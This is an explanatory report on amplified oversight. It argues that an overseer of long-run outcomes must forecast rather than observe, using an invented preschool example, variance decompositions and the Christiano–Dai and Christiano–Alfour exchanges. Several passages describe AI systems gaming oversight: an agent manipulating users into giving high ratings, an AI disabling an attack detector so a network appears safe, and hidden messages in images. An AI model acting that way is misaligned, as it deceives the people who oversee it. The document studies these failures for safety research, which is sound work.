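# Forecasting instead of observing: the limit on how an amplified overseer can judge long-run outcomes

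## Amplified evaluation and the problem it was meant to solve

Amplified oversight is a family of methods for training AI systems in which the people who judge a system's behaviour get help from other AI systems. Researchers designed these methods for tasks that an unaided person cannot assess well, such as planning a city's transit system or defending a large computer network. Iterated amplification, which OpenAI published in 2018, is an early example. Many such tasks are also hard to assess because the results people care about most appear years after training has to take place. A person with a large team of capable assistants can reason better about those results but cannot observe them any sooner.

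### Training signals

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well a system is doing that the training procedure can use to improve it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) notes that machine learning theory usually takes this signal as given. In practice, something has to supply it. The overseer is the person, team or system whose judgments serve as the signal. The agent is the AI system that learns from the overseer's judgments of its actions.

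In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each step, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward, or a total in which later rewards count for less. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that games suit this method because an Atari game keeps a score and a board game ends with a winner. Tasks such as answering emails or running a business have no built-in reward, and the objective exists only in the user's intentions. Their remedy is reward modelling, which means collecting people's feedback on the agent's behaviour, training a second model on it, and using that model to supply the rewards.

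Goals that can be measured quickly and easily have a large advantage because reinforcement learning works by trial and error and needs many trials. Leike and colleagues mention agents that took weeks of real time to learn an Atari game. If measuring success takes one second, an agent can go through 86,400 successive rounds of trial and correction in a day. If it takes twenty-five years, the agent can go through only four in a century. Running many trials in parallel gives more data per round but doesn't increase the number of rounds.

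Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well, but neither can score an economic policy decision, because no single person can take in enough to judge it. A person might judge the decision in the very long run, for instance from several years of economic growth, but Christiano et al. call such feedback "very slow to learn from".

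Developers who cannot get the signal they want often settle for a proxy, a short-run measurement that correlates with the real goal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two may correlate well enough until an agent optimises hard for reported satisfaction. The agent may then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

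### Christiano's account of a world run on proxies

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) extended this worry from single systems to whole societies. Its first half starts with a voter named Bob. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep those that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search it for a message that will succeed. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants cannot use these methods. No quick measurement shows whether the help was any good, so the helper has to understand why a given piece of advice would lead to good results.

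Christiano lists other such pairs. Reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime, and raising someone's reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than helping them live a good life. People already find the more measurable goal in each pair easier to pursue. He thinks machine learning widens this gap because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies but needs a measurement to guide the search.

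In the rest of the story, the proxies stop tracking what they stood for. Companies pursue profit as a proxy for value to customers, and in time they profit most by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Legislation comes to look as if it addresses problems, while people lose the ability to perceive those problems. For a while people notice and fix the measures. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, and people hand the work over to systems that also learn by trial and error to improve something measurable. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

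He has given the same account in interviews. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that if it is easy to train AI systems to increase profits or website visits, the world will become increasingly optimised for those things without getting better at choosing good policies. On AXRP, an AI safety podcast hosted by Daniel Filan, he compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates somehow never come to anything.

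Christiano offers this scenario as what would happen if people fail to build AI systems that try to do what their users want. In the comments under the essay, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve that problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman objected there that the gradual decline looks unstable, because people who had fairly well-behaved AI would use it at once to build better-behaved AI and to reverse things like click-maximising manipulation. This is a serious objection, but it assumes that people can get useful AI help with questions whose answers can't be measured quickly, including whether things are going well. Amplification is an attempt to train AI to give that kind of help.

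### How iterated amplification works

In amplified evaluation, the overseer uses the agent under training as an assistant. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the composite of a person, H, and several copies of the current model, X, working on one problem.

1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion that would help. A copy of X answers it. H asks further subquestions in the same way, up to a fixed number, and then composes an answer A to the original question.
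2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate what H did: which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies. This spares the person from having to work through every example.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions and so produce a large set of question-and-answer pairs.
4. X trains on those pairs until it can give the answers directly, without the intermediate steps.
5. The improved X takes over as the assistant, and the cycle starts again with harder questions within reach.

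In the implementation these processes run in parallel. At first X answers at random, so H in effect works alone. X then learns to copy the simple answers that H can give without help. With those available, H can handle questions that split into simple pieces, and X learns to answer these too. At every stage H with assistants does somewhat better than X alone, which makes the combination worth imitating. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of H. In an idealised case where every question splits into five, six rounds after X has matched the unaided H, its answer stands in for a tree with 5⁶ = 15,625 questions at the lowest level, far more than H could work through alone.

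The composite can also judge actions. It is asked "how good is this action?", and the agent learns to maximise its answer as a reward. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to take this form. In this role, H with assistants is an amplified overseer, who reaches judgments that H could not reach alone.

Their worked example compares two designs for a public transit system. The person splits the comparison into usefulness, cost and risks, then splits usefulness into routes and groups of passengers, and cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Assistants work on the pieces, and the person combines the results, which involves value judgments about tradeoffs. Even an inefficient division is enough if it improves on X alone, because any improvement gives X something to learn from.

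Several pieces in that example are forecasts of how many people will use the system, how often it will break down, and what it will cost to build. The authors considered training on real outcomes instead, but noted that new data on the long-term health of transit systems would arrive only with a ten-year delay. Amplification was therefore partly meant, from the start, to avoid this delay.

The 2018 experiments could not test that use. They covered five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, and a hand-written program stood in for H. X learned nearly as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Depending on the puzzle, it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of worked examples. The program could immediately get correct answers to the most basic questions,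 such as whether two points are neighbours. A transit planner cannot look up how many passengers there will be in ten years. The 2018 paper states that its experiments give no evidence about whether people can usefully divide up real tasks.

Other methods have the same aim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes debate as a method in which two copies of an AI system compete to point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge. In Leike and colleagues' recursive reward modelling, people use agents they have already trained to help evaluate the next one.

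Evidence on how much such help improves human judgment is mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reviews earlier results, including those for CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' outputs. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-related questions. Committees of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% when a model offered up to three candidate answers, and 64.5% when a model divided the task into parts and suggested answers to most of them. On the questions the model got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from about 36% without help to about 21% with either kind of help. The raters were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may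 explain some of these results, and the study tested one round of assistance rather than the full iterated procedure. Still, the largest gain was only two points, and every question had a reliable reference answer before any rater saw it.

### Two preschool programmes

The rest of this report uses a made-up example. A city can fund one of two preschool programmes and asks an AI adviser which to choose. Programme A spends most of the day on letters and numbers, while Programme B gives more time to play and getting along with other children. The city wants the children, who are now five, to be doing well at thirty. The adviser is the agent, its recommendation is the action, and an overseer has to score the recommendation so that the adviser can learn from the score.

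What the overseer can see depends on when the overseer looks.

| When | What the overseer can see |
|---|---|
| At once | The recommendation and the adviser's reasons; the cost, staffing and lesson plans of both programmes; records of earlier programmes |
| After one year | Attendance, test scores, teachers' reports and parents' satisfaction in the programme the city chose |
| After twenty-five years | The health, work and family lives of the children, now aged thirty |

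Only the last row contains the outcome the city wants. Test scores after a year are easy to collect, but they may or may not be closely related to that outcome. Programme A could well produce higher scores but leave its students with worse lives.

Foresight evaluation means judging the recommendation by its expected consequences, while hindsight evaluation means waiting to see the consequences first, which here takes until the children are thirty. Let *a* be the recommendation, *Y* how the children turn out, *U(Y)* the value of that outcome to the city, and *I* everything the overseer knows at the time of judging. The foresight score is the expectation E[*U(Y)* | *a*, *I*], which the overseer works out from their own beliefs. The hindsight score is *U(y)*, where *y* is what happened. If the overseer expects 70 children in 100 to do well under programme B, and value is the share who do well,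 recommending B scores 0.70 today. If only 58 do, the hindsight score would be 0.58, twenty-five years later. An overseer who waits one year and looks at the test scores has a larger *I* but is still forecasting the other twenty-four years.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) generalises these definitions and makes explicit that the foresight score depends on what the evaluator believes after hearing from the AI system, so the adviser could raise its score by making programme B sound better than it is. The paper's hindsight value is simulated, because it averages over outcomes that a model generates. The overseer would read a model's account of the children at thirty instead of waiting to meet them.

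Some researchers deliberately build training methods on foresight. David Lindner, interviewed on AXRP (2025), described a method that rewards an agent's plans when a person judges them good in advance, and gives no such reward to plans that people do not understand. The preschool adviser's overseer has little choice but to forecast, since training cannot stop for twenty-five years after every recommendation. Amplification can supply thousands of careful answers about staffing, costs and earlier programmes, but nobody can yet report on these children at thirty. How far does that limit the judgment of even a very capable amplified overseer, and does it push training back towards test scores and other things a city can measure within a year?

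## Why the overseer has to forecast, and what limits the forecast

Paul Christiano argues for forecasting in an essay on reward engineering, the work of turning people's preferences into rewards that can train an agent. He considers an agent that takes one action and an overseer who scores it with a single number. Even in this simple case, the action's effects can last for decades. Someone who cares only about human happiness may still want the agent to help with basic science, because the science may one day improve cancer treatment.

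Christiano argues that no agent can learn to handle arbitrarily long delays by trial and error, although an agent rewarded for human happiness could in principle use it to discover which actions make people happy. He asks readers to imagine training an agent over a horizon of forty years. The only real approach he sees is a reward that reflects the overseer's expectations, which requires the overseer to predict what will happen and judge how good it would be. He accepts that the competence of such a reward in some sense limits the competence of the learner.

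His one allowance is that the overseer can let the agent act and watch the short-run effects before giving the score. The overseer can also see any data available for training and use it as evidence about what will happen later. In the preschool example, this overseer waits a year for the test scores and still has to forecast later outcomes. Because the children can attend only one programme, the overseer would also have to guess how their first year in the other would have gone.

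The essay also explains why amplification is needed. If an ordinary person supplies the forecasts, training will produce at most human-level reasoning about long-run consequences. Christiano's way round this is to treat good reasoning as a short-term task, which people can supervise, and then to run the reasoning for longer. This raises the limit that one person's reasoning would set. The claim that another limit remains depends on three premises:

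1. Training needs a reward within a limited time after each action.
2. The long-run outcome of the action has not happened by then.
3. Reasoning about what is already known cannot replace an observation of the outcome.

If all three hold, the reward for a long-run effect has to be a forecast, and the evidence available at evaluation time limits how good that forecast can be.

### Whether training can wait

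The first premise is practical, since a reward for a recommendation made in 2026 would not arrive until 2051, probably long after the developers had replaced the system.

A standard way to handle delayed rewards in reinforcement learning is to learn a value function, an estimate of the total reward still to come. Silver and Sutton (2025) note in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that temporal difference learning, one method for learning such estimates, led to superhuman play in backgammon. A backgammon program can learn from a great many finished games, but the preschool adviser would have no finished cases of its own for twenty-five years. Until then, its value function would be another forecast, made by a machine instead of the overseer. Feedback from the intermediate years could shorten the wait somewhat.

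Silver and Sutton criticize foresight evaluation, which they call "human prejudgement". They argue that it usually puts a ceiling on the agent's performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the human rater underrates. Christiano would agree about the ceiling, but unlike him, they think there is a good alternative in "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's effects in the world. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is a better signal than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

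Users can judge a cake within hours. For slower goals, Silver and Sutton suggest signals such as resting heart rate, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. These are real observations, but a city that rewarded its adviser for exam results would first have to forecast how much exam results at six matter for life at thirty. Silver and Sutton would also let users correct the reward through feedback on their satisfaction, but the users have not seen the children at thirty either. The first premise therefore holds for the preschool case but not for cakes.

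### Whether the outcome can come sooner

In some domains a computer can work out the later consequences exactly. A chess move may pay off sixty moves later, but a computer can play out those sixty moves in a moment. AlphaProof, a system that writes mathematical proofs, started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system. The second premise fails in these domains because a long chain of steps takes very little calendar time.

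Nobody can run twenty-five years of a child's life like this. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents trained in simulators did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. A model of child development could produce what looks like a detailed report on the children at thirty, but it would be a forecast computed from what the model's builders already knew, perhaps with some random numbers added.

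A stronger objection is that the overseer could use records of similar past cases, which contain real outcomes. Children who were five in 2001 are thirty now, and an overseer may be able to find out how they are doing. Christiano has said in discussion that collecting ten thousand historical examples of one-year plans seems quite realistic. Records of twenty-five-year plans are scarcer, and each one describes a programme that began in 2001 or earlier, for children who grew up before smartphones and entered a different job market.

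Such records can improve a forecast a great deal, and Christiano's argument is consistent with the overseer using them. They narrow the second premise, because the overseer may well have the outcomes of similar actions, but not the outcome of this one. The overseer also has to judge how well the old cases predict the new one, which depends on what has changed since.

### What reasoning can add

The third premise has a mathematical counterpart. Let *x* be a written record of everything the overseer knows and *y* a written description of the outcome. The mutual information between them, *M*(*x*, *y*), is the number of bits that *x* saves in the shortest possible description of *y*. Now suppose a program *q* processes *x* into a new document *z*, such as a long analysis of the two preschool programmes. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* contains a proof that, up to a small constant,

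*M*(*z*, *y*) ≤ *M*(*x*, *y*) + *K*(*q*),

where *K*(*q*) is the length of the shortest description of *q*. If *q* is a short set of instructions, the analysis holds hardly any more information about the outcome than the record did.

The last term matters for amplification because an AI assistant is a long program. A large language model has billions of parameters, which store a great deal of information about schools, families and past policies that the overseer may never have read. Consulting the model can therefore give the overseer new information as well as better reasoning, so the overseer's knowledge must include whatever information the assistants can pass on.

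Reasoning can be valuable when it adds no information in this sense. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but a person who needs the primes can't use the product until someone factors it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of information that accounts for the observer's limited computing power. Unlike the classical quantity, this usable information can grow through computation. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery* (2026) makes the same distinction in physics between what the data contain and what a researcher with limited computing power can extract. Amplification lets the overseer use more of the information in the evidence. The third premise is true as long as it means only that reasoning cannot extract more information than the evidence contains.

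An overseer can also gather new information. The city's overseer could interview families, visit classrooms, run a six-month trial, or pay someone to trace the former pupils of a programme that nobody had followed up. Assistants could help by working out which study would change the forecast most. An amplified overseer who commissions research can therefore do better than one who only thinks. But research takes time. A trial that follows children from age five to thirty takes twenty-five years no matter who commissions it, and a study that ends before evaluation time can measure only what has happened by then.

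### The information limit

Let *U* be the value of the outcome. As before, *I* is what the overseer knows at evaluation time, and it now includes what the assistants know. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is the conditional expectation E[*U* | *I*], the average value among all cases that look the same given *I*. The variance of *U* across cases then splits into two parts:

Var(*U*) = Var(E[*U* | *I*]) + E[Var(*U* | *I*)].

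The first part is the foreseeable variation, which is how much the best forecast differs from case to case. The second is the variation that remains among cases the overseer cannot tell apart. For example, two cities with identical records might choose the same programme, and their children might still turn out differently. The information limit is the accuracy of E[*U* | *I*], the best forecast anyone could make from *I*.

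A real overseer gives some judgment *J*, which may fall short of that best forecast. The average squared error of *J* is

E[(*U* − *J*)²] = E[(E[*U* | *I*] − *J*)²] + E[Var(*U* | *I*)].

No cross-term appears, because *J* uses only *I*, and the remaining surprise, *U* − E[*U* | *I*], averages zero whatever *I* contains. Amplification can shrink the first term on the right by bringing *J* closer to E[*U* | *I*]. The second term does not contain *J*, so better judgment cannot change it and only a larger *I* can. On average, more information never increases that term, though a particular piece of news may leave the overseer less certain.

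The numbers in this version of the preschool case are invented for illustration. Suppose that, across many cities in this position, the share of children doing well at thirty has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (a variance of 100), and that 30% of that variance is foreseeable from what anyone knows at evaluation time. Suppose also that an unaided overseer's forecast explains 10% of the variance and an amplified overseer's explains 25%.

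| Forecaster (all figures invented) | Variance captured | Average squared error | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the average | 0% | 100 | 10.0 |
| Unaided overseer | 10% | 90 | 9.5 |
| Amplified overseer | 25% | 75 | 8.7 |
| Perfect reasoner with the same information | 30% | 70 | 8.4 |

*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) defines a forecaster's completeness as the reduction in error it achieves compared with a naive rule, divided by the largest reduction possible with the same information. In this table, the unaided overseer's completeness is 10/30, or 33%, and the amplified overseer's is 25/30, or 83%. Amplification has removed most of the avoidable error, but the typical error has fallen by less than one percentage point.

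### Gaps in reasoning, gaps in information and an unpredictable world

The term E[Var(*U* | *I*)] mixes facts that the overseer could have learned with events that nobody could have foreseen. To separate them, let *W* be everything that feasible research could discover by evaluation time, including *I*. Then

E[Var(*U* | *I*)] = E[Var(E[*U* | *W*] | *I*)] + E[Var(*U* | *W*)].

The first term on the right is the error from missing information and the second is the error from unpredictability in the world. If the remaining 70 points of variance in the preschool case divide into 20 and 50 (also invented numbers), the amplified overseer's squared error of 75 consists of 5 points from imperfect reasoning, 20 from missing information and 50 from unpredictability. More assistants can reduce the 5 and more research can reduce the 20.

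A study of real children gives examples of these gaps. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock et al., 2024) followed up a competition in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict school grades at age fifteen from 12,942 pieces of survey data gathered between birth and age nine. The best entry explained only about a fifth of the variance. Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or much worse than the best algorithm predicted.

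Better questions might have reduced some of the errors by capturing facts that the survey missed. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning and her grandparents helped her get into a better school. Her grade average was predicted to be 3.04 out of 4 but was 3.75. Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but in the interview she described physical fights and being put out of the house. Her average was predicted to be 2.71 but was 1.25.

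Bella's case was different because her father died unexpectedly after the last survey the algorithms could use. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. No questionnaire at age nine could have recorded those events. These are explanations after the fact, and Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events may have caused the errors. The study also concerned individual children. A forecast for a city would cover thousands of them, and accidents like the death of one parent largely average out over a group that size. The effects of a recession or a change in the school system don't average out, because everyone is affected at once.

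The competition also had a reasoning gap. Researchers had only 2,121 children to learn from, and even if all 12,942 survey items had been yes-or-no questions, there would have been 2^12,942 possible sets of answers. No algorithm can learn the average grade for each set from so few cases. Lundberg and colleagues point out that data on more children would reduce this kind of error but would not change the limit. More questions per child would raise the limit, but might make learning harder. Research and amplification therefore work best together, because each new kind of evidence gives the overseer more to reason about.

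In practice it is hard to know which gap caused a bad forecast. Fudenberg and colleagues could estimate the limit in the experimental data they analysed because the same situations came up many times, so they could get close to the best possible accuracy by finding the best prediction for each situation separately. They found that the best model of how people invent random sequences was only 24% complete, which left much room for better theories. A leading model of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, so better predictions there would need new kinds of data. A city choosing a preschool programme can't estimate the limit this way because it has no large stock of identical cities to average over.

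Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, go further and argue that nobody can know when all the reducible error has gone. In their view, an outcome is unpredictable only relative to a given set of information, and one that looks random today may become predictable with better measurement. Poor results like those of the grades competition therefore don't establish a fixed limit, and no real overseer could know the 30% in the preschool example. But their framework still includes some true randomness, and they expect more of it when the event is further away. For example, it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than two elections later.

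### A chain of twenty years

A simple model shows how quickly foresight can fade. Let *X*₀ be the state of something today, such as how well a school system is working, on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Each year's state depends on the year before plus fresh chance events:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = 0.9 *X*ₜ + √0.19 *ε*ₜ₊₁,

where the *ε* terms are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficient √0.19 keeps the variance at 1. Neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.9, so the system looks very stable to anyone watching it from one year to the next. The correlation between today and year *n* is 0.9ⁿ, and the square of that is the share of the variance in year *n* that today's state explains.

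| Years ahead (invented model) | Correlation with today | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.5% |

The forecaster in this model knows the equation and today's exact state. Earlier history would not improve the forecast, because today's state already contains all the relevant information from it. Even with perfect reasoning and all the information available today, the forecaster cannot explain 98.5% of the variance in year 20. If today's state is two standard deviations above average, the best forecast for year 20 is only about a quarter of a standard deviation above average.

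Christiano's allowance for short-run observation improves the forecast only slightly here. An overseer who waits one year before judging can explain 1.8% of the variance in year 20, compared with 1.5% without waiting. The overseer would have to wait until year 17 to explain half of it.

These results depend heavily on the yearly correlation of 0.9. If it were 0.99, today's state would explain 67% of the variance in year 20. Some real effects hardly fade at all. For example, a bridge built in the wrong place will stay there. Other systems become unpredictable much faster than the chain. Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, and *As good as it gets* puts the limit of weather prediction at roughly two weeks.

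Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, think that forecasting the future of companies and countries is like forecasting the weather. They think that looking further ahead at first requires more skill and data, but that beyond some horizon even a very sophisticated forecaster does no better than simple rules of thumb. They illustrate this with what they call a cartoon, not with data, and acknowledge that they have not proved their claims. If they are right about a given decision, an amplified overseer's advantage over an ordinary one would shrink towards nothing as they tried to forecast further ahead.

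### Forecasting well enough to choose

An inaccurate forecast can still help the city choose between the programmes, because an unforeseen recession that harms both groups of children equally would not change which one is better. Christiano favours comparisons for a related reason. He imagines an overseer who estimates how happy Alice will be in a year if she drinks a cup of coffee and how happy she will be if she does not, then subtracts one estimate from the other. The errors in the two estimates would be larger than any effect of the coffee. He hopes that an overseer who compares the two options directly will make errors proportionate to the small difference between them.

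Suppose the invented percentages from the preschool case apply to the difference between the two programmes, and that this difference follows a bell curve around zero across cities. If the forecasts are well calibrated, a forecaster who captures a share *r*² of the variance picks the better programme with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, the unaided overseer 60%, the amplified overseer 67%, and a perfect reasoner with the same information 68%. A forecaster who captures only 1.5% of the variance, as in the twenty-year chain, would be right 54% of the time. Amplification would improve the choice in about 7 of every 100 cities. Even a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would pick the worse programme in about 32 of the 100.

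## Whether the limit matters if the agent cannot see further either

Like the overseer, the agent has to forecast long-run outcomes because it can't observe them in time. When the preschool adviser makes its recommendation, it can't see how the children will be doing at thirty, so it has to choose based on what it expects. If the overseer knows everything the adviser knows and forecasts well, it is hard to see what the adviser's training loses by using forecasts instead of observed outcomes.

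Christiano's essay on reward engineering contains a version of this reply. He concedes that no reward will capture people's preferences perfectly, but suggests that a reward that captures them "for all that the agent can tell" may be just as good. He means that when two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent should be unable to predict which one people would prefer.

### The argument from equal ignorance

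Let *G* be everything the agent knows when it acts and, as before, let *I* be everything the overseer knows when scoring the action. The overseer rewards action *a* with a forecast of its value, *J*(*a*) = E[*U* | *a*, *I*]. If *I* includes everything in *G*, the reward that the agent expects is

E[*J*(*a*) | *a*, *G*] = E[E[*U* | *a*, *I*] | *a*, *G*] = E[*U* | *a*, *G*].

The right-hand side is also the reward the agent would expect if it were rewarded for the real outcome, so the two rewards rank its options in the same way. Suppose that, from the same evidence, the overseer and an adviser choosing in 2026 both expect 70 children in 100 to do well under programme B and 66 under programme A. The real figure for B may be 58 or 75, but the adviser expects 70 and recommends B under either reward.

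For a single case, the overseer's forecast may even be a better training signal than the real outcome. The outcome depends partly on luck that nobody could foresee, and training would need many cases to average that luck out.

The equation covers one choice by an agent whose knowledge stays fixed, but an agent can also learn about the world from its rewards. From real outcomes in a thousand cities, the adviser would learn things about preschools that nobody knew before, and its later recommendations would improve. Forecasts can convey only what the overseer already knows. If the agent and overseer are equally ignorant, then, relying on forecasts doesn't distort the agent's incentives, but the agent still misses what it would have learned from real outcomes.

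The equation also depends on *I* including everything relevant in *G*. Under this condition, which researchers call informed oversight, the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows about its action. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why the condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. While choosing an action, the agent may have thoughts that the overseer never has. For example, an agent might solve a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and submit part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds won't match that part, so it can't tell whether the part belongs to a full solution.

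The Sudoku agent could show the rest of its work. Arbital also describes a harder case, in which the overseer wants cat pictures without hidden messages but can't detect the messages, so it has to give every picture the same score. A comment under the entry points out that there can be a short proof that a picture is bad, but no short proof that one is good. The preschool adviser could likewise show the overseer its evidence for programme B, but it would be much harder for the adviser to show that it knew of no evidence against the programme.

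An overseer's mistakes distort the agent's incentives only when the agent can predict the mistakes. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the overseer's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. An agent that cannot predict the errors has no reason to choose an overrated plan. If the agent can predict all of them, it will choose the most overrated plan, which on average scores about 12.5 points too high, even though the overseer is just as accurate as before.

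### Effects that neither can foresee

Suppose a recession in 2045 makes one of the two programmes much less useful than the other, and nothing known in 2026 points to it. The argument from equal ignorance works well in this case, because the adviser doesn't know about the recession either and so can't exploit the overseer's ignorance of it.

Christiano relied on a similar point in December 2022, in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour asked how AI assistants could judge plans that could destroy the world when nobody could try them out. Christiano replied that neither a well-behaved AI nor a badly behaved one would have practised them. He worried that an AI might deliberately disempower people with whatever abilities it had. To prevent this, the assistants' answers only need to be at least as correct as the beliefs the agent is acting on.

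This standard rules out harm that the agent can foresee, but the city also cares about harm that nobody can foresee. If the city picked the worse programme, it would be just as badly off whether or not its adviser had foreseen the result.

### Regularities that the overseer cannot state

The argument fails when the agent has learned something that the overseer hasn't. Suppose the adviser has trained on decades of school records and found a faint pattern in staffing, bus routes and enrolment that predicts which programmes will fail. The pattern is spread across millions of parameters, and nobody can put it into words. The overseer still expects 70 children in 100 to do well under programme B and 66 under A, but the pattern implies only 58 under B in this city. If the reward follows the overseer's forecast, training will favour recommending B, and the adviser will have no incentive to use what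 it has learned.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, asked Christiano in the comments on the reward engineering essay why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but amplification could raise that level later. Alternatively, the agent could explain each action.

Christiano mainly objected that this would sacrifice competitiveness, meaning that the safer training method would produce less capable systems than the alternatives. He asked Dai to suppose that some action X has good results but that it is very hard to discover why. He thought regularities like this might be very important to intelligent human behaviour. An overseer who approves only what it understands would not approve X. Amplification might eventually help it understand X, but by then a more capable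 agent would be finding more sophisticated actions that the overseer could not yet understand.

On the earlier preschool figures, an adviser with the amplified overseer's foresight would pick the better programme in 67 cities out of 100, but in only 60 if it were held to the unaided overseer's level. A developer who found a way to use the adviser's full knowledge would have a better product to sell to the other cities.

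Christiano thought explanations would help only partly. Sometimes the overseer needs a hint about why an action is bad, and an agent seeking approval has little reason to give one. Other knowledge comes from complicated regularities in the training data that a hint can't convey. He also found it unclear what it would mean in practice to accept only actions the overseer understands, because any real action has some consequences the overseer understands and many it doesn't.

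Some researchers are willing to give up some performance for safety, as with MONA, the foresight-based method that David Lindner described on AXRP.

Dai also asked whether a very expensive overseer would make the method uncompetitive. Christiano answered that a developer could limit the cost by using the overseer rarely. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the agent, scoring one action in ten roughly doubles the total cost. Dai doubted that this would be enough, because an agent trained by such an overseer might have to use much of its computing power to model the overseer's judgments, leaving less for finding good actions.

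### Actions that work for unknown reasons

A famous move in the board game Go shows how much an overseer can miss by relying on expert judgment. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where it estimated a human would play about once in 10,000 times. Professional commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. If its training had rewarded only moves that experts approved in advance, AlphaGo would probably have learned to avoid moves like this one.

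AlphaGo had learned from human games and then from playing against itself, with training that favoured whatever led to wins. This process can find a good move even if no one can explain why it is good. But the experts' difficulty with move 37 was in the reasoning, since they knew the rules and could see the whole position. An overseer who could consult AlphaGo's own evaluation might have scored the move fairly, and amplification is meant to provide that sort of help.

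Go, like backgammon, supplies a great many finished games to learn from, while the preschool adviser has no equivalent. The adviser might find by trial and error that an unusual timetable raises test scores within a year, but it would have no comparable evidence about the same children at thirty.

Dai asked why an overseer couldn't approve action X because it had worked, without knowing why it worked. Christiano replied that the agent might then know something the overseer didn't, such as why the result was bad even though it looked good. In his example, someone rewards an AI system whenever their computer network appears safe from attack. The system looks for actions that will lead this person to conclude that no attack took place, such as disabling whatever would have detected the attack.

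Judging an action before its outcome doesn't remove the danger of deception, because forecasts draw on past results. Christiano noted that an overseer will sometimes expect X to go well because "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past". An overseer who reasons this way may count past deceptions as successes, but refusing to use such reasoning means giving up competitiveness.

Dai pointed out that people can make the same mistake without an AI system. Someone might try several ways of protecting a network, happen on one that fools the attack detector, and do more of it. The deception can spread without anyone knowing about it, as long as people keep repeating whatever scores well on a faulty measurement. A system that tries far more options than a person is more likely to find one that fools the measurement. Similarly, a city might have a long record of preschool programmes that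 were counted as successes because the children's test scores rose. An overseer who relied on that record would carry its errors into the forecast for the new programme.

### Giving the overseer the same data

One remedy is to let the overseer's assistants learn from everything the agent learns from. Christiano defended this idea in his discussion with Alfour, who had proposed a scenario in which it would be needed. In the scenario, people and their AI assistants are good at judging plans up to a day ahead. The planning AI then becomes able to plan years ahead and gets approval for a harmful long-term plan.

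Christiano asked how the planning AI could have gained this ability without years of practice. It might have used deductive reasoning or repeated a short prediction step many more times. Whatever the answer, he asked why the supervising AI couldn't do the same. Alfour suggested that the planner might learn by acting in the world. It might search the internet for teaching techniques and try ten of them, with only the last one working. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the same ten experiments.

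The simple design they discussed has one neural network with two outputs:

- The planner proposes actions. People judge the likely consequences with the supervisor's help, and their judgment provides the planner's reward.
- The supervisor answers questions about the effects of those actions. People judge the accuracy of its answers, again with its help, and training adjusts it accordingly.

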